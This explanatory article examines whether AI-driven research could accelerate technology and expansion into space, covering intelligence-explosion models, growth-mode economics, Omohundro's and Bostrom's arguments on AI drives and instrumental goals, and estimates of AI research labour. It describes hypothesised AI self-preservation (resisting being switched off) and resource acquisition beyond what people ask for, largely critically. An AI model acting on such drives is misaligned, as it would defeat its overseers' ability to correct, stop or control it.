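# AI-driven technological progress and the speed of expansion into space

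## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work of scientific and technical research, and some researchers expect them to do most of it within years or decades. A few writers draw a much larger conclusion. If AI systems took over invention, they argue, technology could advance far faster than people have ever advanced it, and the machines or their makers could soon settle the solar system and later other stars. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has forecast something close to this whole sequence. Most others have argued for one part of it and left the rest alone, so it helps to set the claim out as a chain of five steps:

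1. AI systems do research. They form hypotheses, design experiments, write code and interpret results about as well as human researchers do.
2. Research effort, meaning the total input of thinking by people and AI systems into finding new ideas, grows far faster than the number of human researchers.
3. Machines build machines. Automated factories turn out robots and more factories with little human labour.
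4. Industry moves into space, where it runs on sunlight and on material from asteroids, moons and planets.
5. Replicating probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination, leave for other stars.

The argument assumes throughout that someone or something wants to expand into space. An AI system able to build a probe might have no inclination to build one, and a government that could afford an asteroid mine might prefer to spend the money at home. The third step also follows from the second only if more thinking leads to better technology, which is an unstated assumption. How much technology a given amount of thinking yields is an empirical question.

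### Good's intelligence explosion

The first two steps go back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). Nobody did, but his error about timing doesn't affect the argument.

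The argument has a gap. By definition, the machine can improve on human designs, but it doesn't follow how large the next improvement will be, or the one after that. The explosion depends on the process repeating, as the philosopher Toby Ord makes explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, capability grows more than a hundredfold after fifty rounds. But if the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never passes about 21 per cent, however many rounds there are.

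*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) illustrates the missing number with the first human-made nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. If the average had been slightly below one, the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent. The example shows only that a small difference in the return on each round can determine whether a process dies out or runs away.

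*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) presents a current form of Good's idea. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the co-authors, as are staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It says preliminary evidence suggests this could happen, which is a weaker claim than Good's "unquestionably". The definition concerns progress in AI, and a general speed-up of technology or the economy is a separate thesis, a distinction Yudkowsky also insists on. The claim about space depends on both.

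### Doublings, and growth whose rate rises

Arguments about fast growth are easiest to follow in doublings. A quantity's doubling time is the time it takes to become twice as large. For modest growth rates, this is roughly 70 divided by the yearly percentage, so a quantity doubles in about 35 years at 2 per cent and ten years at 7 per cent. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, a millionfold increase twenty and a billionfold increase thirty. A thousandfold increase therefore takes about 350 years if the doubling time is 35 years, and about ten years if it is one year.

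Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays the same. It can also shorten as the quantity grows, and Ord sets out the standard way to write both cases in one equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here A is the growing quantity (for Ord, the capability of AI systems), t is time and k sets the pace. Growth is exponential when r = 1, and when r is above 1 each doubling takes less time than the one before. At r = 2 each takes half as long, so if the first doubling takes ten years, the second takes five and the third two and a half. Continued forever, the equation fits infinitely many doublings into the first twenty years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. Some limit takes effect first, though the curve may still describe a large part of the growth.

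A rising growth rate does not always make a quantity infinite by a finite date. Ord's counterexample is an equation in which A grows at the rate A log A. Its doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series whose sum has no upper bound. The quantity eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite at every date. Since physical limits would stop any real process after a finite number of doublings, the useful questions are how many doublings are possible and how long each one takes.

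### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson says the world economy has shortened its doubling time at least twice. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted a few exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Each curve represents a "growth mode", an era in which output doubled at a steady pace until a faster mode replaced it. Hanson later gave rounded figures for general readers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. The right-hand column below multiplies them by ten.

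| Era | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | about 2.5 million years |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 9,000 years |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 150 years |
| A further era, if the pattern repeated | a week to a month | ten weeks to ten months |

The last row is an extrapolation. Farming grew some 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry some 60 times as fast as farming, so Hanson supposed that the next jump might be similar in size. (Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives about three months and about three weeks, somewhat longer than the range he printed.) His technical paper shows how much the answer depends on the fitting method. One version of the model gave a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years, while the version he preferred gave about two weeks. By December 2000, the abstract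 of the paper's final version gave the doubling time in days.

The exponential curves fit the record well, with an average error below 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, the kind of curve that r = 2 produces. Hyperbolas also have a poor forecasting record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to human population and published it under a title that gave the date of doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth then slowed. Hanson also tested his own models using only the data up to 1900. The simpler one forecast a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold rise, while the one he preferred forecast only a 22-fold rise.

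That preferred model has done worse since. It implied that the doubling time would shorten from 15 years towards about six, with the transition centred on 2020, but world output has recently grown at roughly 3 per cent a year, a doubling time of more than twenty years. The older data are also unreliable, because the output figures for prehistory come from rough population estimates and the assumption that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Other readings fit the data too. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the Cold Takes site, leaves open whether the modern era is a new mode or the latest stretch of a continuous acceleration. Growth has been roughly constant since 1900, as Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* notes, which counts against a simple version of continuous acceleration. Doubling times have shortened enormously before, but two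 transitions are too few to estimate the size of a third, let alone its date.

Hanson also has a reason, independent of the curves, for linking a third transition to AI. He argues that an invention that improves one sector cannot speed up a whole economy by much. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cheapen manufacturing capital, which made up less than 10 per cent of US output. Wages took about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that replaces human labour would affect nearly the whole economy. Hanson was thinking of software copies of human brains, which would not need to be cleverer than the originals because the growth would come from copying them cheaply and quickly. While Good's argument required machines that surpass people, Hanson's requires only machines that match them on most mental tasks and cost less.

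### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the most widely discussed recent statement of the case, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To convey the pace, they imagine the events after 1925 happening ten times as fast, so that the first people walk on the Moon in mid-1929 and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours.

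A century's worth of progress needs a unit, and the one that economists usually reach for is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In the common textbook form,

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each contributes. A is TFP. If a country uses 10 per cent more labour and 10 per cent more capital and produces 15 per cent more goods, its TFP has risen by about 4.5 per cent. Nobody observes A directly. Economists compute it as whatever the growth of inputs leaves unexplained, so it takes in better management and better laws along with better machines.

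MacAskill and Moorhouse take 1.25 per cent a year as the normal pace of TFP growth. A century at that pace multiplies TFP by about 3.5, and fitting the same gain into a decade requires growth of about 13 per cent a year. They reach their conclusion with a standard economic model that links research effort to technology. For the space claim, the choice of TFP as the measure matters as much as the model. Because TFP is an average over the whole economy, they argue that enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could add up to a century's worth in a decade, even with no progress at all in medicine or high-energy physics. They may well be right, but a world could then have its century of progress and still lack a cheap way off Earth, because steps three to five need particular physical technologies that a rise in the average doesn't guarantee.

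### How far away everything is

The fourth and fifth steps involve such different distances that using the word "space" for both obscures most of the difficulty. Astronomers measure the larger distances in light-years. A light-year is the distance light travels in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres. Voyager 1, the fastest spacecraft now leaving the solar system, moves at about 17 kilometres a second.

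| Journey | Distance | Time for light | Time at Voyager 1's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to the main asteroid belt, at its nearest | about 180 million km | 10 minutes | 4 months |
| Earth to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun | 4.2 light-years | 4.2 years | 75,000 years |
| Across the Milky Way, our galaxy | about 100,000 light-years | 100,000 years | 1.8 billion years |
| Earth to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy | about 2.5 million light-years | 2.5 million years | 44 billion years |

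(The times in the last column are for straight lines at constant speed. Real routes inside the solar system curve around the Sun and take longer, while some asteroids pass much closer to Earth than the main belt.)

The nearest star is over 200,000 times as far away as the asteroid belt, while Andromeda is about 25 times as far away as our galaxy is wide. Measured as a ratio, the hardest jump is therefore between the fourth step and the fifth, and a civilisation that could cross the galaxy would already have solved many of the problems of leaving it. Faster progress in engines could shorten the trip to Proxima Centauri from 75,000 years, but never below 4.2 years as measured from Earth, because nothing travels faster than light.

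### Why the steps need separate judgements

Each step could happen without the next. AI systems might match good researchers but need so much computing hardware that the world can run only a few of them. Research effort might increase greatly while technology hardly speeds up. Chan and colleagues, who take the intelligence explosion seriously, concede that even generally superhuman AI may not accelerate technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. Automated factories might cover deserts on Earth while nobody wants to buy anything made in orbit. An industry spread across the solar system might have enough sunlight and ore to last beyond anyone's planning horizon, and never send a probe beyond it because the probe would bring no return for decades.

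Evidence for one step does not support another either. For example, AI systems' record of writing software is directly relevant to the first step but hardly helps us judge whether a spacecraft can brake at the end of an interstellar journey.

A claim that depends on several steps can be unlikely even when each step is at least as likely as not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives the five steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The probability that all five happen is then about 0.13. Including a 0.7 probability that someone with the means also wants to do it lowers the result to about 0.09. Certainty about the first step would raise that only to 0.10.

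Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Probes to other stars look far-fetched for today's civilisation, but much less so for one that already runs factories among the asteroids, so multiplying today's odds for each step taken alone gives a figure that is too low. The product is also the probability of this one route only. It doesn't include the possibility that people reach the stars slowly, over many centuries and with little help from AI.

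## Why an AI system might pursue innovation and resources

The claim about space depends on an AI system having a reason to innovate and expand, and writers have suggested several. Technology and resources help with almost any other aim, so a system might pursue them whatever its purpose. Its designers might reward it for learning new things, or a company or government might tell it to innovate. Each of these reasons could hold without the others, and they support different steps between research and expansion into space.

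### Omohundro's drives

The idea that almost any aim leads to technology and resources owes much to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). He considered a system that understands its own design and can change it, and asked what it would do whether its goal was to win at chess, prove theorems or bring about world peace. He expected four "drives":

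- **Efficiency** means getting more from the same resources, through better algorithms, better data compression and eventually structures built atom by atom. A system would have reason to develop nanotechnology if none existed.
- **Self-preservation** follows because a chess machine that someone has switched off wins no more games.
- **Acquisition** means obtaining more matter, energy and space. Omohundro thought it would lead to fusion reactors and space exploration, since most resources are in space: "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship."
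- **Creativity** is the search for new ways to serve the goal. He expected it to push systems towards innovation, particularly if their goals were open-ended.

A drive here is a tendency that a system will act on unless its goals give it a reason not to. The list of drives has changed over time. The abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) lists the same four drives and links acquisition to "rapid physical expansion and imperialism". The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) omits creativity, as does *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), which has self-improvement as the fourth drive instead. In these later versions, innovation comes from the other drives, because better technology makes existing resources go further or gives access to new ones. A system would then innovate only to the extent that the results were worth the effort.

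The argument has several premises, which are easier to judge one at a time:

1. The system has a goal that concerns the real world, and it chooses the actions it expects to serve that goal best.
2. As it improves itself, it gets rid of inconsistencies that waste resources, so it behaves more and more like the rational agent of economics textbooks.
3. Every action uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), and for almost any goal more of these give a better result.
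4. Better technology gives a better result from the same resources, or brings new resources within reach.
5. Most matter and energy lie beyond Earth.
6. The system will therefore develop technology and expand into space, unless its goal or its circumstances give it a reason not to.

The rational agent in the second premise picks the action with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_w P(w \mid a)\,U(w)$$

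Here a is an action, w is a possible outcome, P(w | a) is how likely the agent thinks w is if it does a, and U(w) is how much the agent values w.

Omohundro supports the second premise with an example of circular preferences. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive round in circles, wasting fuel. According to a theorem based on work by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent free of all such weaknesses must act as if it maximised expected utility. Evolution removes only the weaknesses that animals run into, but a self-improving system could look for weaknesses before running into them.

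The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is less sure that an AI system would correct its inconsistent beliefs. An agent that never expects to be offered bets that exploit slight inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and correcting them takes effort. The theorem also places no limit on what an agent values, so a consistent system could value leaving the asteroids alone above everything else.

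The first premise rules out more software than Omohundro's examples suggest. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a chess program's goals have meaning only within its search space. The program compares board positions, which don't include power cables or bank accounts. The objection succeeds against ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro's chess robot has a utility function that counts future games in the real world, and its model of the world includes the possibility of being unplugged. His argument therefore applies to systems that plan over the real world, and it gives no reason to expect that every capable system will do so.

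### Bostrom's instrumental goals

Bostrom uses the term "instrumental goals" for things an agent pursues because they help with something else. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, he notes, but most file them because trouble with the tax office would interfere with their other plans. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The candidates he discusses are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

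An AI system would have reason to pursue a new technology only if the benefits outweighed the resources needed to develop it, learn to use it and fit it in with everything else. Bostrom is most confident about a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which he thinks would have reason to perfect whatever technologies helped it shape the world, probably including self-copying probes. But he notes that even this system might have no use for a technology, value abstaining from it, have made a binding promise not to develop it, or fear that it would destabilise the system's own rule.

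His case for unlimited resources depends on probes copying themselves. Building and launching one working probe would therefore give access to a large part of the observable universe, if nobody else lives there, so even modest benefits could justify expansion. A system that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build computers that plan for the planet or defences that protect it. Even a system whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as checking didn't sacrifice anything it cared about.

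That proviso matters because delay often works against a system's goal. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Inventing a better vehicle first would delay the delivery.

Delay is an even larger obstacle to interstellar expansion. In a footnote, Bostrom considers an agent that discounts the future, so that a benefit counts for less the later it arrives. Suppose a probe costs c and brings in resources worth R, d years after launch, and the agent discounts at a yearly rate ρ. A launch t years from now is then worth

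$$\frac{1}{(1+\rho)^t}\left(\frac{R}{(1+\rho)^d} - c\right)$$

to the agent today. Bostrom points out that discounting shrinks the costs of a far-off launch along with its benefits, so the agent never reaches a date after which expansion stops being worthwhile. The formula bears this out, since t only scales the whole expression. But the delay d is inside the brackets, where it can make the result negative for every launch date. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, resources that arrive 50 years after launch must be worth more than 11 times the cost of the probe. If they arrive after 500 years, they must be worth about 39 billion times the cost. An impatient system might mine the asteroids and never leave the solar system.

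### Objections to instrumental goals

Gallow argues that Bostrom's thesis rests on a faulty inference from what would be useful to have to what an agent is likely to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take time he would rather keep and he might fail anyway. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also distinguishes what is useful to an agent from what it is likely to pursue. Some people answer that acquiring resources would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer already assumes something about what the system wants.

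Gallow then tests the second claim directly. He reasons that if a system's intelligence gives no information about its goals, we should treat its desires as a random draw. His model scores every possible world by how well it satisfies those desires. All worlds have the same expected score, scores above and below that average are equally likely, and each world's score is independent of the others.

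When an AI system faces a single choice between building a spaceship and staying at home, every set of desires that favours building has an equally likely opposite that favours staying by the same margin. The system is therefore as likely to favour building as staying, whatever the spaceship could do.

Some biases appear when the system has more than two options. If the scores follow a bell curve, the system is more likely to choose an option whose outcome is fairly certain, because averaging over many possible outcomes moves an option's expected utility towards the middle. Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires, as Bostrom expected, and a bias towards choices that leave more options open later.

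To illustrate the last of these, Gallow imagines a new prize each day and a game that ends when the system takes one. If there are 100 prizes, only one plan takes the prize on the first day, so a system that can commit itself to a plan will very probably wait. This bias may favour gathering resources such as ore and energy, which can serve many later plans. But keeping options open also makes the outcome less predictable, so the biases can conflict, and Gallow, replying to a critic, says he has no idea which would be stronger in a particular decision. Both his draft and the published version, *Instrumental Divergence*, conclude that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. Gallow finds no bias towards technology or resources as such.

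This result depends largely on the assumption that scores are independent. In Gallow's model, knowing that a system values a world with ten telescopes doesn't help predict whether it values a world with eleven. Most of the desires in the model are jumbles that nobody would try to build into a machine. If a system instead always prefers more of some product, such as telescopes or temples, ore is useful whichever product it is, and the odds that the system collects ore are no longer even. Gallow accepts that objections should target his probabilities, but he asks critics which ones they would use instead.

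The goals of real AI systems will come from training and from what customers pay for. The case that these systems would converge on pursuing innovation and resources therefore has to rest on evidence about those goals, not just on our ignorance of them.

Instrumental convergence arguments rely on the claim that resources promote an agent's goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that existing philosophical accounts of "promoting" do not support the dangerous conclusions people draw from these arguments. On one kind of account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but whether it does depends on the alternative it is compared with. Building a mine, for example, may raise the chance of success compared with doing nothing and lower it compared with buying the ore. Comparing every option by expected utility avoids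 this problem, but it again raises Gallow's question about which desires to expect.

Even an AI system that seeks resources may not seek them above everything else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because they may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Similarly, an AI system could want the asteroids but leave them alone because people had asked it to.

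A settlement programme lasting thousands of years also needs goals that last as long. Omohundro and Bostrom both expect agents to protect their goals from change, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require them to. If this is right, a system could start to expand and later abandon that goal without making any mistake in reasoning.

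### What tests on today's agents could settle

Gallow ends his introduction by calling for less speculation and more careful empirical work. Language-model agents, which are language models that can use tools and take many actions in a row, make some of that work possible. An experimenter can put an agent in a simulated world with fuel, money or computing time, give it a task that requires none of them, and count how often it collects them anyway. Making the agent work for each unit would test Gallow's distinction, because an agent might take free fuel but refuse to work for it. A run with no task could show whether the agent explores or invents things without instruction.

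Tests of whether AI agents hoard resources would provide little evidence about their aims over centuries. Language models learn from human writing, which often describes people saving money and conquering territory, so an agent may hoard fuel because the test resembles a strategy game. It may also infer from its instructions that it should keep itself supplied. Its goal usually comes from those instructions, and the next user can give it a different one. A high rate of hoarding would still matter to anyone planning to give such agents real budgets. But it wouldn't establish that the agents had a lasting goal of their own, and a low rate wouldn't rule out such a goal in later systems.

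### Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity

Omohundro treats innovation as a by-product of other goals, whereas Schmidhuber makes discovery a goal in itself. In *Falling Walls*, an essay for Scientific American, he describes systems with "artificial curiosity", which he has worked on since 1990. These systems invent their own experiments and earn rewards for solving problems they could not solve before.

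His formal theory measures this progress by compression. A system that has found a pattern in its observations can store them in fewer bits, because it can record the pattern once and work out the rest. Let h stand for everything the system has observed, C_old(h) for the number of bits it needs to store h before a round of learning, and C_new(h) for the number it needs afterwards. In simplified form, the reward is

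$$r = C_{\text{old}}(h) - C_{\text{new}}(h)$$

Suppose a system watches three lamps, each either on or off at each of 1,000 clock ticks. Before it has learned anything, it needs one bit per tick to record each lamp.

| Lamp | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| On or off at random, with equal odds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| On at random 90 per cent of the time | 1,000 | about 470 | about 530 |
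| Repeats a fixed ten-tick pattern | 1,000 | about 20 | about 980 |

(The second row leaves out the few bits needed to record the odds.) The repeating lamp gives the largest reward the first time the system watches it and none after that, because there is nothing left to learn. A curious system therefore has reason to look for patterns it has not yet found and to ignore both pure noise and anything it already understands.

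Schmidhuber expects systems of this kind to leave Earth. According to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, he told an audience in 2016 that there would be trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt in 2050, and that AI would colonise the galaxy a few million years later. The article's headline wrongly dates the colonisation of the galaxy to the 2050s. Growing from one factory to a trillion takes about forty doublings. If the first factory had started work in October 2026, the number would have to double about every seven months to reach a trillion by the end of 2050.

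His timetable for expansion across the galaxy varies. In the Scientific American essay, it takes a few hundred thousand years, and expansion through the rest of the reachable universe takes billions. The far edge of the Milky Way is roughly 75,000 light-years from Earth, so the expansion would have to average about a quarter of the speed of light to get there in 300,000 years, but only 2.5 per cent to get there in three million. In a speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said that the expansion would begin this century and that AIs would travel by radio. They could do so only where receivers were already in place, and he concedes in the essay that installing them would take considerable time.

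The formula alone does not lead to this forecast. A theorem about prime numbers or the rules of an invented game can bring as much reward as a better rocket engine, so curiosity does not favour useful technology in particular. It does not favour territory either, because a builder would learn almost nothing from the trillionth robot factory built to the same plan.

Curiosity would give an AI system reason to expand to the asteroid belt only if more energy, computers and instruments were the best way to keep learning. Schmidhuber implies this when he notes that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. This is the instrumental argument with learning as the final goal, so the same objections apply. Learning is still a favourable case for that argument, because it has no obvious stopping point and a system that had learned what it could on Earth would have a reason to look elsewhere.

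Schmidhuber has another argument that does not depend on curiosity. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he predicts that once anyone can give a self-improving AI whatever goals they like, people will choose many different ones. Physics and the available resources will then determine which goals help AIs multiply. Suppose 999 systems stay at home and one copies itself every year, as do all its copies. After ten years, 1,024 systems expand and 999 do not. One expanding system is enough, as long as its copies keep its goals and nobody stops them. A government or an AI system strong enough to police the solar system could prevent this.

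In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017), the physicist S. Jay Olson applies similar reasoning to alien species. He suggests that even if most of them were like monks who had given up worldly gain, a carelessly designed superintelligence could accidentally set off a vast expansion. Olson relies on Omohundro and Bostrom for the claim that such drives exist, so his suggestion is not independent evidence for that claim.

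### Innovation on instruction

An AI system might work on inventions because its owner tells it to, even if it has no drive or curiosity of its own. According to Bostrom, one way to predict what a superintelligence would do is to look at the goal its designers gave it, provided they can do so reliably. The motive then comes from the people in charge, who have plenty of reasons to automate research. Companies want new products and lower costs, states want better weapons and medicines, and AI developers already compete to automate their own research.

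Commercial incentives are the best-supported reason to expect AI systems to innovate, because they assume nothing unusual about the systems. They are a much weaker reason to expect expansion into space. A company has reason to mine an asteroid only if the metal, or whatever it can make from the metal in orbit, sells for more than it costs. Omohundro compared AI systems with companies that exist to maximise profit, but most companies have shown no interest in leaving Earth. Shareholders also discount future returns, which counts heavily against sending a probe to another star.

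A state or a rich enthusiast might pay for a probe anyway, for science or prestige. If the probe could copy itself, a single launch might be enough, since nobody would have to pay for the copies. But a probe built to study one planetary system and report back has no need to copy itself, and its owners might well forbid it to.

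## How fast AI research labour could grow

The second step of the argument depends on a very large supply of artificial researchers, since a few would hardly change the pace of technology. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, but an AI developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow.

Developers can increase the supply of AI research labour in three ways. They can use more training compute, the calculation that goes into making a model, to produce a more capable model. They can improve algorithms, which reduces the calculation needed to train or run a model of a given ability. They can also use more chips to run more copies of a model.

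### Estimates from recent trends

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort in human equivalents, the number of people working remotely who would contribute as much. They start with the falling price of using AI models. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) from its model GPT-3.5. By early 2025, a smaller model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04 for the same amount. They estimate that efficiency was improving about tenfold a year. The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so if all the gains went into running extra copies, the number of AI researchers would grow 25-fold a year.

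They also give two cases for the decade after human parity, the point at which AI systems together can do almost all the thinking work that human researchers do. In the conservative case, a shortage of electrical power has stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Algorithms still improve 2.5-fold a year and computing power for running models doubles each year, so AI research labour grows fivefold a year. In the aggressive case, it continues to grow 25-fold a year.

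| | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research effort, aggressive case | 25-fold | 2.6 months | about 100 trillion-fold |
| AI research effort, conservative case | 5-fold | 5.2 months | about 10 million-fold |
| Human researchers | 4 per cent | about 18 years | about 1.5-fold |

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe 25-fold growth as 600 times faster than 4 per cent growth, dividing 2,400 per cent by 4 per cent. Doublings are a fairer measure at such speeds. Measured that way, AI research effort grows about 80 times as fast as the human workforce in the aggressive case and about 40 times as fast in the conservative one. If 100,000 AI systems, each as good as a human expert, joined the world's roughly ten million researchers, they would match the human total in about 17 months at the faster rate and in just under three years at the slower one.

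The tenfold efficiency gain is the weakest part of the estimate. Falling prices are imperfect evidence for it, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept thinner margins. MacAskill and Moorhouse also base the figure on "effective training compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. This was growing more than tenfold a year, and they say that doubling it roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. But in their own footnote's calculation for language models, halving the running cost takes four times the effective compute. Tenfold growth in effective compute would then cut running costs only about 3.2-fold, and the number of AI researchers would grow about eightfold a year.

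*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects more recent figures from several research groups for most of the inputs.

| Input | Growth per year in the 2025 paper | Growth per year in the 2026 collection |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5-fold | 4- to 5-fold, with few data since 2024 |
| Algorithms | 3-fold | 1.5- to 10-fold |
| Chips | 2.5-fold (for running models) | 3.3-fold (all AI chips) |
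| Human staff | 4 per cent (researchers worldwide) | 2- to 3-fold (all staff at leading AI laboratories) |

If the share of chips that run models has stayed the same, replacing 2.5 with 3.3 raises the original estimate from 25-fold to 33-fold. But Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what laboratories spend on running AI researchers, so it is unclear how many of those chips do this. They do cite a July 2026 report by OpenAI that the share of its research compute running internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. By reassigning chips to this work, a company can increase its AI labour much faster than it buys chips, but only until most of its chips are doing that work.

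The estimates for algorithms disagree partly because they measure different things. The low ones, 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, while the tenfold estimate covers all of training. Combining the lowest figure with the less favourable conversion from training to running costs gives about ninefold growth in AI researchers a year, and combining the highest with the more favourable conversion gives about 150-fold. Even at ninefold growth, AI labour doubles roughly every four months, so it is growing far faster than human labour on any of these figures.

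The gap between small and large models suggests that the conservative case may not be very conservative. If the best algorithmic gains come from training at ever larger scales, progress may slow once training runs stop growing. If algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, research effort would triple each year and grow about 59,000-fold over the decade, compared with ten million-fold at the faster rate.

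All these estimates assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the usual model therefore implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. The 25-fold figure is about efficiency and chips. Before human parity, a developer could run 25 times as many copies of a model that chooses poor research questions and gain very little. The objection is somewhat weaker after parity, because each extra copy is as good as an expert.

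### The software feedback loop

Factories, electricity and money limit how fast the number of chips can grow. Software progress might not be limited in this way if AI researchers improve the programs they run on.

Like the chain reaction in the first section, such a loop dies out if each round adds too little to the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier introduced in 1959. It presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next model a little sooner, but it did not set off runaway progress in photocopiers.

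To find the condition for AI software, let A be its efficiency and S the research effort that goes into improving it. Economists commonly assume that

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

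Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers, so S is proportional to A and

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k' A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where k′ is another constant. Each time A doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The loop accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. In the equation from Ord in the first section, this corresponds to r = 1 + λ − β.

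If λ is 0.6, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before when β is 0.5, and about 11 per cent more when β is 0.75. The table below assumes that the first doubling takes six months and includes steady growth for comparison.

| Growth in software efficiency | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | Steady doubling | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 3.7 years | 5 years | 8.3 years |
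| Millionfold | 5.6 years | 10 years | 32 years |
| Billionfold | 6.5 years | 15 years | 99 years |

The two loops look similar at first. The first thousandfold gain takes only about twice as long in one as in the other, but the billionfold gain takes 15 times as long. An observer a year or two into such a process could easily mistake one case for the other, particularly if other inputs were also changing.

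### Estimates of λ and β

When research effort grows steadily, the ratio λ/β is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. The loop accelerates if the ratio is greater than 1. It is 1.2 in the faster case above and 0.8 in the slower one.

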